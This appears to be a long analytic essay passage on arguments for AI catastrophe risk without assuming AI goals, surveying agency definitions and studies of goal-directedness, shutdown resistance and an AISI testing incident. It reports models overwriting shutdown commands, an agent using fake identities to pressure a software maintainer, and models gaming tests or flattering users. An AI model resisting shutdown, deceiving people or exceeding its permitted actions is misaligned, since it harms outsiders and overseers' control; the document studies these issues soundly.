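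Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers known as Luddites destroyed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, film and television writers in the United States have demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance to AI could be stronger than earlier movements, because many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. AI may also spread at different speeds in different countries, because the European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and China's government keeps tight control over its economy. This would make a single worldwide loss of control less likely.

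Organisations can slow the adoption of AI even when nobody protests. One reviewer of Critch's post doubted its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. If firms need decades to reorganise around AI, people have longer to notice what they are losing and to change the rules.

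These are good reasons to doubt that any of the scenarios is the default, but weaker reasons to think that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing Riots were often short-lived. In one version of Critch's story, people ask their governments to shut the production web down, but the governments can't do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Delay helps only if people act before they become that dependent.

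Jedlička does not expect the resistance to be peaceful. People whose livelihoods depend on AI might form one political bloc and people who have lost their livelihoods another, and the conflict between them could become severe before anyone builds the technology they fear. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society that the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause, much as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money.

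## Whether a goal-free premise still predicts harm

The accounts of competition and selection replace Carlsmith's argument with a different one. One could instead keep his argument and rewrite only the fourth premise, which predicts that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives. A version that doesn't mention objectives has to give another reason to expect this behavior.

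Even in the original wording, a "misaligned goal" need not lead to catastrophe. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a misaligned goal. A catastrophe requires a much worse fault, such as caring far too little about people losing power, or caring so much about something else that their loss hardly counted. The faults researchers have seen are smaller. One program, rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. A replacement for "misaligned goal" must therefore also explain why the power-seeking would go far enough to be catastrophic.

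### Rewriting the premise

In terms of behavioural steering, the premise is that some deployed systems will steer towards outcomes nobody intended and will get past people's attempts to stop them. If this is true, serious harm is likely, at least where the outcome takes a lot of power to reach. The first half is plausible if Soares is right about long tasks. The second half also requires that systems that can get past missing files and broken tools can get past human interference, and that they keep steering towards the same outcome when people interfere.

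A commenter on Soares's post gives a reason to doubt that targets stay the same: many human wants come and go without people trying to preserve them. Someone may start an apple pie business while pies are profitable and close it when they aren't, without ever trying to preserve the aim of making pies. Another commenter replied that the pies were only a means, and that the owner's desire for money is much more persistent. So the extra assumption depends on whether an AI system has anything like the desire for money.

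In Flint's terms, the premise would be that some deployed systems, together with their surroundings, will tend towards a small set of configurations that are bad for people, and will return to that set when people intervene. Anyone who accepts this premise must accept that harm will follow, because the premise already includes the harm. A more modest premise, that some systems will be powerful optimizers, is easier to support but does not imply harm. A program that computes the square root of two reliably reaches a tiny target without threatening anything people need, such as oxygen. To predict harm, one must also assume that the system's target conflicts with something people need.

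A counting argument supports a prediction of harm only if reaching the system's target uses up huge amounts of whatever is available. Suppose people need the temperature, the oxygen level and the water supply each to stay within a particular tenth of its possible range. If a system pushed all three to values unrelated to human needs, they would all be acceptable only one time in 1,000. But most tasks don't involve changing any of them, and a system that ignores the oxygen level will usually leave it as it was. Instrumental convergence is the usual reason to expect a system to use up so much.

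If agency is defined by a capacity profile, the premise would be that *some deployed systems will be very autonomous, effective and good at planning, and so will seek power in harmful ways.* The second part doesn't follow from the first. Carlsmith requires advanced capability because it makes any power-seeking worth taking seriously, but capability is not a reason to expect power-seeking. Similarly, a locksmith's ability to get into houses is not a reason to think he is a burglar. To support the inference, one could add Dung's goal-directedness to the profile, or add that some users will tell the system to seize power for them. If a million people have access and one in 100,000 tries this, there will be ten attempts. That is alarming, but it is no longer the danger Carlsmith describes, because the users intend the power-seeking.

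The last version is about influence: *some deployed systems will have great influence over things people depend on, and people will be unable to correct them in time.* Some harm then follows from ordinary errors, and a long failure of electricity or payments could plausibly cost a trillion dollars. But this version doesn't involve any system seeking power. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah treats gathering power as a consequence of goal-directed behaviour, not its defining characteristic. A premise about influence assumes the consequence without the goal-directed behaviour that would cause it. Getting from accidents to permanent disempowerment therefore requires assuming that something else makes the influence grow, such as competition between companies or selection for programs that spread.

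### Thin and thick notions

A definition of agency weak enough for everyone to accept may not imply any danger, and strengthening it until it does may reintroduce goals under another name.

Grace (2021), setting out an argument of Shah's, notes that a concept of goal-directedness thin enough to fit any behaviour can't imply AI risk, because not all behaviour threatens humanity. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches, yet perfectly maximises a utility function that favours whatever its twitching causes.

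Thick notions of agency bring goals back in various forms. Flint's definition includes a target set, the causal test of Kenton and colleagues identifies a utility variable, and Abel and colleagues think that any judgement about agency depends on a chosen frame, which includes a principle for deciding which goals count. Christiano's complaint about the two meanings of "want" shows how an argument can run into the dilemma, by using a thin meaning to get the reader's agreement and then a thick one to conclude that there is danger.

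The dilemma is less serious for behavioural steering than it looks. Behavioural steering does reintroduce a target, but Rehak objects to attributing intentions, and a target need not be an intention. A stronger objection is that a neural network may not steer towards any one outcome. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* strengthens this objection by raising the problem of how an observer could tell a goal from the same goal with an extra condition. A coding agent might be steering towards "the tests pass" or towards "the tests pass, unless someone tells me to stop". If nobody has ever told it to stop, its behaviour fits both descriptions equally well, even though the difference between them is what matters for safety.

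Two definitions of optimization do without goals, but neither predicts harm on its own. Measuring optimization in bits works for anything with a ranking of outcomes, including Katja Grace's fire, but doesn't show whether the outcome is bad. Flint's target set can include the harm, but to predict that harm, someone has to show that a real system is heading toward it. The system still doesn't need a goal in the ordinary sense. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* imagines a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse counts as aiming for the black hole depends on how one models it, but we can predict where it will end up either way. Dropping the goal helps us see how to prevent this, because a mouse with better goals would end up in the same place.

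The dilemma is most serious for capacity profiles. Nearly everyone can accept a measured time horizon, but it isn't enough to infer that a system will resist shutdown. When Dung adds goal-directedness, the profile helps to explain power-seeking, but sceptics can then deny that the system is goal-directed.

An account of agency based on influence partly avoids the dilemma. The dilemma assumes that a system's danger must come from what it tends to do, but a dam's danger does not. Measuring influence requires choosing which outcomes to count, but human needs can determine that choice. The dilemma returns with the claim that the system will try to gain more influence. An account based on selection avoids the dilemma even for that claim, though selection alone predicts harm far short of catastrophe.

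### Why past behaviour might not continue

The hardest part of the premise, whichever notion one prefers, concerns situations that haven't happened yet. No AI system has disempowered humanity, so nobody has seen what leads up to it.

Shah illustrates the difficulty using two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One works out the best move from the rules, and the other looks up each position in a table. Under the normal rules they play identically, no matter how many games we watch. If someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second loses to almost anyone.

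Shah uses the same reasoning against definitions of agency based on Dennett's intentional stance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) argues that a system is an agent, relative to an observer, if the observer can reliably predict it by treating it as having beliefs and goals. In the discussion of that post, Shah accepts this as an account of the human concept of agency but denies that an argument for AI risk can rest on it. Suppose that for a year, treating a system as pursuing a goal has correctly predicted everything it did, and that nothing it did involved human extinction. We want to know whether the predictions will still be right in a situation where they imply that the system will cause extinction. Calling the system an agent doesn't answer this if being an agent only means that the predictions have been right so far. Shah suggests that anyone who defines agency this way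 should conclude that AI risk "wasn't actually about agency".

Shah suggests that the missing reason could come from the mechanism inside the system, a measured trend that we can extend, or the bias of the training process, meaning its tendency to produce some solutions more often than others that would do equally well in training.

jbkjr replied that we could require the goal-based description to predict new situations as well as familiar ones. Building such a description would take further assumptions about how the system thinks and what training tends to produce, but these would explain why the intentional stance works without replacing it as the meaning of "agent". Shah agreed. The definition survives, but it contributes a way of asking the question and no part of the answer.

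Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every situation that training includes. For example, developers might train a system to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. Suppose the engineer never makes a mistake during training. The system could learn to say whether the code is correct, or to say what the engineer would think. Both would earn a perfect score, however many examples of this kind the developers added. The answers would differ on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

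Friedl and colleagues prove that if training doesn't favour any one of several equally capable systems, it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal outside training. The theorem also covers systems that only answer questions, such as the Scientist AI. But actual training might favour the system with the right goal or the one with the wrong goal, perhaps because it is simpler. Shah's third kind of evidence matters because the theorem doesn't show which one training would favour.

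The post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes the same ambiguity for power-seeking. It gives three possible explanations for a system that behaves in whatever way training rewards most. The system may care about reward itself, or about being the version that developers deploy. It may want power for some long-term purpose and behave well in training to get deployed. Or it may have a patchwork of habits, such as flattering users and writing code that passes only the tests it expects. All three kinds of system look the same in training. After deployment, the one that wants power might disable the systems that monitor it, while the one with a patchwork of habits would be unlikely to carry out an unprecedented plan competently.

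Even if the premise doesn't use the word "goal", steering towards an outcome and acting from habit can still look the same in training, as they did with the CoinRun agent.

Trends are the easiest evidence to collect without mentioning goals. The rise in time horizons is a trend in what systems can do, but the premise needs a trend in what they do when people interfere, such as how often they continue after being told to stop. A mechanism would be more informative than a trend. The AI company Anthropic proposes one in its "persona selection model", which treats a language model as an author who can write many characters and the AI assistant as one of them. We could then predict the assistant's behaviour in a new situation by asking what such a character would do. This is the sort of reason Shah asks for. However, we usually predict what characters will do from what they want, so a sceptic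 would find goals in this explanation too.

### Whether robustness is evidence about new obstacles

A defender of the behavioural definition can answer that Shah asks for too much. A system that has overcome many different obstacles has already coped with situations that were new to it, which is evidence that it will cope with the next new situation.

A standard formula shows how strong the evidence could be. If we begin with no idea of a system's success rate and see it overcome *n* obstacles in a row, the probability that it will overcome the next is

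(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is 2/3 after one success and 21/22, or about 95 percent, after 20 successes in a row. Success under varied conditions also makes it less likely that the system relies on memorised responses. Twenty obstacles that can each be present or absent give 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations, and a system that copes with any of them probably hasn't stored a separate response to each.

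Several theorems support part of this reply. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows that a system has to learn how causes work in its environment if it is to adapt well when conditions change. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something similar about tasks with many steps. They consider an agent that achieves every goal of up to *n* steps nearly as often as the best possible agent would, with a shortfall of at most a fraction δ. Someone could then work out from its choices the probability *P* that an action leads to a given result, with an error of no more than

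√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

If *P* is 0.5 and the shortfall is 10 percent, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can do 11-step tasks and at most 0.024 for one that can do 1,001-step tasks. Competence at long tasks therefore requires an accurate model of the world, which is close to Carlsmith's requirement of strategic awareness. Agents that optimize only for the immediate result of each action don't need such a model.

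But having a model of the world does not give an agent a goal. Richens and colleagues explain that one can work out behaviour from a goal and a world model, or a goal from behaviour and a world model. They prove that one can also work out the world model from behaviour and a goal. Their theorem assumes an agent that accepts whatever goal someone gives it, much like the obedient robot of MacDermott and colleagues. Such an agent would understand what being switched off involves and might still allow it.

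The world model can also have gaps in the situations where an agent would be dangerous. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent needn't learn about very unlikely events. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends these results to agents that sometimes act at random and see only part of their surroundings, by treating decisions as bets. Suppose one side of a bet wins 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. An agent that achieves 90 percent of the best possible success rate must choose the wrong side only 15 percent of the time, so it must have registered something about which side is better. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent registers distinctions its tasks never test. If no task ever involves a person trying to stop the agent, we can't infer from its good performance how it represents being stopped.

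The 95 percent figure has the same weakness, because the formula assumes that the next obstacle is of the same general kind as the earlier ones. A missing file and an engineer reaching for the off switch are both obstacles in Soares's sense, but a system may have learned to treat them differently. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical bounds on how well behaviour alone can predict what an agent will do in new environments, assuming that a world model guides the agent's behaviour. Robustness can make resistance to shutdown more likely, but it doesn't establish that a system will resist.

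Generalisation can also make good behaviour more likely to continue. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and later, in a setting with many keys, collected the keys and ignored the chests. He thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. If getting past 20 varied obstacles is evidence that a system will get past the next one, then obeying 20 varied instructions to stop is evidence that it will obey the next.

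People worried about AI risk usually argue that a system with harmful goals might obey only while it is being tested. That is a good reason to trust a system's obedience less than its competence, but it assumes the system has goals. Someone who doesn't attribute goals to the system needs another reason, such as the tendency of training to favour systems that behave well when people are watching. On this point, the goal-based argument explains more than the goal-free one.

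### Laptops and mice

Shah also objects that definitions of agency based on the intentional stance are too broad to predict danger. In the discussion of *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he mentions relatives who have no better way of predicting what their laptops will do than to treat them as pursuing goals. If that makes a laptop an agent, and agents are dangerous, the relatives should worry that their laptops will take over the world.

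The objection depends on an ambiguity in "the best way to predict it is to assume a goal". This could be true because the observer knows so little that a poor description is the best available, or because assuming a goal predicts the system's behavior accurately and precisely, even in new situations. Only the second is a reason for concern. Shah thinks people making some arguments for AI risk may rely on the first without noticing. They don't know what a superintelligent system would do, so they fall back on imagining that it pursues a goal, and then apply that assumption to extreme situations in which they should be much less certain.

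One reply in the discussion is that agency alone isn't enough to make a system dangerous. A good definition should count a mouse as an agent without implying that mice are dangerous. On this view, danger grows with the system's optimization power, as represented in our best description of the system. This answers the objection about mice but concedes that agency is only one ingredient of danger. It also doesn't help with Shah's relatives, who might think their laptops are both stubborn and extremely clever.

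The post suggests a better answer to the laptop problem, which is to ask which description gives the shortest program for predicting the system. For the twitching robot, a program that prints "twitch" repeatedly is much shorter than one that models the world and selects the action whose consequences match a utility function. So the robot isn't goal-directed, however an observer thinks of it. Similarly, Orseau and colleagues would compare how well a goal and a mechanism predict the system, and someone who knows how laptops work can supply a mechanism that predicts them better. However, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) finds that there are generally many ways to interpret a given system as an agent, and questions whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

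Another commenter doubts that the test would be very useful. To find out whether a goal gives the best description of a proposed AI system, we would have to work out how the system would behave and compare this with the behavior we would expect from various goals. If we could do that, we could check directly whether the system would deceive us.

Learning how a system works can also change whether people count it as an agent without making it less dangerous. Shah observes that when people learn how something works, it stops seeming intelligent. Researchers may one day understand a coding agent so well that they can predict every command it runs without mentioning a goal. If agency depended on the observer, the system would then no longer be an agent, but it could still delete the same files.

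### Comparing the notions

The table applies the four tests for a replacement to each notion, with the misaligned goal of the original premise for comparison.

| Notion | Does it separate dangerous systems from harmless ones? | Can we apply it without knowing the goal? | Does it predict behaviour in new situations? | Can sceptics and believers both accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goal | Only if we say how bad the fault is | No | Yes, if we have found the right goal | No |
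| Behavioural steering | Only if we say which obstacles the system can overcome | Partly, by searching a class of targets | Partly, if new obstacles resemble old ones | Mostly |
| Optimization | Only if we say which target and disturbances matter | Partly, by choosing a target set | Partly, within the basin of attraction | Mostly |
| Capacity profile | Partly, by showing how much harm is possible | Yes for autonomy and efficacy | Only what the system can do | Yes, if it leaves out goals |
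| Influence and correction | Yes for accidents, no for power-seeking | Yes, once we choose a frame | Only how far an error could spread | Yes |

Some of these entries could change with new evidence. To test the entry for behavioural steering, researchers could train systems on long tasks without interruption, and then interrupt them. If the systems that were best at getting past ordinary obstacles were also the most likely to get past people who tried to interrupt them, and this held for many kinds of system, "partly" would become "yes". If the two were unrelated, Soares's argument would lose its fourth step, and the entry would be close to "no".

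The misaligned-goal premise gets a "no" for whether it can be applied because researchers can see so little inside a neural network. A fair test would use pairs of systems that behave identically in training but pursue different goals outside it, like the two judges of computer code. Researchers who didn't know which system was which would try to tell them apart by examining their internal workings, then predict how each would behave in new situations. If they succeeded, the main practical objection to using goals in the premise would no longer hold.

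A capacity profile would predict more if it included a system's willingness to use its capacities. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that estimates what an agent can do, then measures how much of this ability it uses for a given task. The method requires a task, but the tester can supply one, such as the system keeping itself running. If systems used little of their ability for that task unless told to, a high capacity score would be less worrying than it is now.

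The most important finding about influence would be that it grew without anyone asking for it. A company could test this by giving many copies of a system more permissions than their work requires, letting them run for several months, and recording whether they used, kept or added to the spare permissions. If their access expanded regardless of the work they were doing, people would have a reason to expect influence to increase, even if they never agreed on what the systems were trying to do.

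## Whether current systems are better described with or without goals

The simplest goal-based description of a language model is that it is trying to do what its user asked. If that is right, it should fully use its abilities on the task, as a person who cared about the result would. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) tested whether eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do this.

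### How much of their ability models use

A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may be unable to measure blocks accurately, or it may be able to and not bother. To tell these apart, Everitt and colleagues first tested each ability separately. They used the results to simulate how well the model would do on a larger task if it used all its abilities fully, and compared this with what it actually achieved:

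goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

Suppose random choices produce towers 15 cm tall on average, full use of the model's abilities would produce 16.2 cm, and its actual towers average 15.9 cm. Its score is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

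The tests took place in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one task, the model had to stack the two tallest. It could measure each block any number of times, with a typical error of 10 percent per measurement. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the error. One measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 is off by only 0.2 cm. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while the program replaced the model's moves with random ones or interrupted the model with text from Wikipedia.

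Most models didn't use all their ability, even on tasks this small. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, then built its towers without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level it was capable of.

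The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. In a separate test, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on the other tasks also did more rebuilding, except for the Gemini models. This gives the goal-based description some support, because that description identifies a tendency that carries over from one task to another.

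The results also fit a model that is pursuing something besides its assigned goal, such as finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short, and that the score covers only the goal in the prompt. A sceptic who doubts that models have goals can still accept the score, reading it as the share of a model's ability that shows up in its assigned work. The results are also old by the field's standards, since the researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the simulated world's replies.

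*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a similar unevenness. The agent it tested coped with changes to its surroundings that didn't make the task harder, and with tasks that required an intermediate goal. But goal-like cues irrelevant to the task affected its behaviour. Predictions of its behaviour based on its assigned goal would be right in some new situations and wrong in others.

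### Whether failures follow a pattern

A system that fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal should tend to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for such a pattern by giving models the same task many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Suppose two machines should each put 100 litres of water in a tank. One always puts in 110, so its average squared error of 100 is all bias. The other puts in 90 half the time and 110 half the time. Its average squared error is also 100, but its average result is correct, so the error is all variance. The first machine behaves as if it were aiming for the wrong amount, and the second as if it couldn't aim. Hägele and colleagues call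 the fraction of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, and on software repairs, usually with at least 30 attempts at each task. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions take more reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. When asked about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed desire to stay switched on.

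Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as consistent or less so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

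Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence is a fraction, so it doesn't measure how many errors a system makes. A system that almost never fails can score high if its few failures are inconsistent, while a broken one that gives the same answer to everything scores zero. One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that the team had studied only whether errors are consistent across attempts.

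To see how much this matters for AI risk, suppose a system does something harmful in a fraction *p* of its runs. If we score a harmful run as 1 and a harmless run as 0, the total error is *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. A system that carried out the same carefully planned theft in one run out of 100 would score 0.99. Its behaviour would be inconsistent between runs, but its behaviour in the run with the theft would be very easy to describe in terms of a goal.

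The tasks also had clear correct answers. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to matter more where developers specify the objective badly, and they think their results make bad specification a relatively more important problem. Their evidence favours describing mistakes in exams and software repairs without goals, but it is of little use for deciding how to describe a capable agent with a badly specified task.

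### Lessons from ape-language research

People can also see goals where there are none. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. Summerfield, Luettgau and their colleagues wrote it at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

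In the 1960s, two researchers began teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which looked like a phrase she had invented. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee called Nim, but after recording their sessions and counting the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was a string of 16 signs repeatedly requesting an orange. Nim might have been making signs almost at random until food arrived.

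Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what counts as scheming, and language that attributes more of a mind to models than the results justify. In one study, for example, models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of its games, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was hacking. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacking because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also have been playing badly.

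They advise using mentalistic terms carefully rather than banning them. Before saying that a model deceived someone, a researcher should show that it gave false information while keeping an accurate representation of the truth. They also compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly but doesn't necessarily want to hurt anyone off stage. Similarly, a model that blackmails a character in a fictional office may not blackmail anyone in a real one.

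Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several replies from the researchers they criticise. One is that a model capable of scheming is dangerous whether or not it tends to scheme. They agree that this is a risk, but of a different kind, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. Another is that the stakes are too high to wait for rigorous evidence. They answer that the importance of a danger shouldn't change how we assess the evidence for it, and that weak studies damage the whole field's credibility. They concede that their comparison with chimpanzees fails in one respect, because chimpanzees' abilities were not improving every few months.

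### Avoiding shutdown or finishing the task

In one of the disputed experiments, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut themselves down. Some models overwrote the shutdown command, sometimes even when explicitly told not to.

When a model in an experiment fails to switch itself off as instructed, the cause could be self-preservation. Summerfield and colleagues suggest that it could also be contradictory instructions, since such experiments may tell a model both to solve as many problems as possible and to switch itself off. They compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. Nobody would consider the model a threat to humanity if it wavered between the two.

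Russell's coffee robot suggests another explanation, that the model keeps running only because it can't finish the problems if it is shut off. Varying the experiment would help distinguish the three explanations.

| Change to the experiment | If the model wants to keep running for its own sake | If it is trying to finish the problems | If it can't tell which instruction takes priority |
|---|---|---|---|
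| Say that shutting down takes priority | It still resists | It mostly stops resisting | It stops resisting |
| Ask for the shutdown after the last problem | It still resists | It complies | It complies |
| Tell it to abandon the problems but keep running | It complies | It sometimes carries on | It sometimes carries on |
| Leave more problems unsolved | No change | It resists more | No change |

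Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind made the first of these changes in 2025. Once the instructions said clearly that shutting down took priority over the remaining problems, the models they tested stopped resisting. This is strong evidence against a general desire to keep running, at least in those models. It doesn't distinguish between the other two explanations, because a model that is pursuing its assigned task will also behave differently when someone changes the task.

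Palisade later reported that several newer models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when instructed not to. Confusion about priorities is a less convincing explanation for this behavior, but the models could still have been trying to finish the problems. Asking them to shut down after they had finished would be a better test of self-preservation.

### One incident described in three ways

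AISI had an incident in its own testing a year after some of its researchers warned against reading too much into contrived scenarios. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, which Fourie describes, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

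AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means.

Described in terms of goals, the agent wanted to solve the challenge and deceived people in order to solve it. AISI gives a similar explanation, attributing the agent's actions to the task it had been set and the deception to its persistent pursuit of that task. If this description is right, we should expect the agent to deceive people again whenever deception looks like the best way to finish a task, and to stop once it has what it needs. The remedy would be to train the agent to care more about the people it might harm.

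Someone who describes the agent as steering would say that it kept returning to the same outcome after each obstacle, one of which was a person. After a public challenge to its code, the agent considered continuing under a new identity. If so, we should expect the agent to look for another route when one is blocked, particularly on hard tasks. This suggests limiting what the agent can access, monitoring it as it works, and making it stop and ask after a certain number of failures.

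A capacity profile would record that the system had high autonomy and planning ability, that AISI had given it high efficacy by connecting it to the internet, and that nobody had stated the limits of its task. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* similarly argues that agents can cause damage without an agenda of their own if they have a broad goal and access to the real world. On this view, we should expect similar trouble from any equally capable system in the same position, and much less once somebody corrects the instructions. The remedies are to state the limits, check that the task is solvable, and give the system no more access than it needs.

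The details of the incident suggest that the capacity profile is not a complete explanation. Some agents acted this way even when their instructions were correct. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent. The other case was one of 35 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 3 percent. The difference might be because Mythos 5 was more capable, but it could also reflect what each model was inclined to do with its abilities. The comparison is imperfect because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

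The goal-based description has a different weakness because the same behaviour can come from a bad goal or a false belief, as Levine's delivery drone illustrates. Mythos 5 might have been willing to hurt people, or might have believed that the people were part of the test.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this by running simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A mistaken belief therefore doesn't fully explain the behaviour. A settled goal of avoiding harm doesn't fully explain it either, unless something prevented the model from using what it knew. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

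In four earlier incidents that Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Accurate instructions might have prevented the harm in those cases. But the simulated copies of AISI's test suggest that Mythos 5 can't be relied on to behave well even when it has the information it needs.

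This is better evidence than most by the standards of *Lessons from a Chimp*, because AISI counted every run and the later investigation added controlled comparisons. Calling the behaviour deception is also reasonable, since the agent made up the false identities itself and so presumably had an accurate record of who was behind them. But we can't infer from nine runs of one model on one challenge how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, and AISI does not claim that we can.

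Most of the changes AISI announced would make sense to someone who doubted that the agent had goals. They include tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during the test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Even when AISI (2026) went on to investigate the model's alignment, it defined alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. The goal-based description is more useful for deciding how to train the next model, because developers need to know whether to correct its beliefs, its reasoning or its goals.

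### The 2023 forecasts about long tasks

These results partly test Soares's claim that systems able to do long tasks will also want things in the behaviourist sense. Models can now finish some day-long software tasks, and AISI's agents kept trying different approaches to a hard challenge. Ability and persistence have risen together, as Soares expected, although this part of his claim is nearly true by definition.

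Everitt and colleagues' results complicate this a little. Among their eight models, ability on the separate skills was only weakly related to how fully a model used them. So greater ability doesn't automatically bring greater persistence, at least on short tasks with blocks. Developers may have had to train for persistence separately, and they had good commercial reasons to do so. The inconsistency Hägele and colleagues found is less of a problem for Soares's argument, because they studied how models fail, while he wrote about what it takes to succeed.

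Soares further argues that a system good at getting past obstacles may also get past people, and there is now a real example. Mythos 5 treated a person's refusal as something to work around, without being told to. But it took no unauthorised action in 34 of its 43 runs, and none of the agents tried to break out of the sealed environment or attack AISI's own systems, so they didn't treat every barrier as an obstacle to overcome.

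Christiano's reply to Soares, that people can change what such an agent wants by changing its prompt, has also held up fairly well. In AISI's test, the agent was pursuing its assigned task, and in the Google DeepMind experiment, a clearer instruction ended the resistance to shutdown. The evidence so far shows capable agents using harmful means to achieve assigned ends. There is much less evidence for Soares's separate prediction that systems will pursue ends nobody gave them.

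Repeating AISI's test in a simulation, with an explicit ban on involving outsiders, would test Christiano's view directly. If the ban worked as well as the clearer shutdown instruction did, the agent's aims would be under its operators' control, as he describes. They would not be if the agent found reasons why the ban didn't apply. A small test couldn't show that the ban was reliable, because when something never happens in *n* independent runs, we can be about 95 percent confident only that its rate is below 3/*n*. For 43 runs that limit is 7 percent, and lowering it to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a violation.

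Even 3,000 clean runs would be unconvincing if the model behaved well because it recognised a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because those models were more aware of being evaluated.

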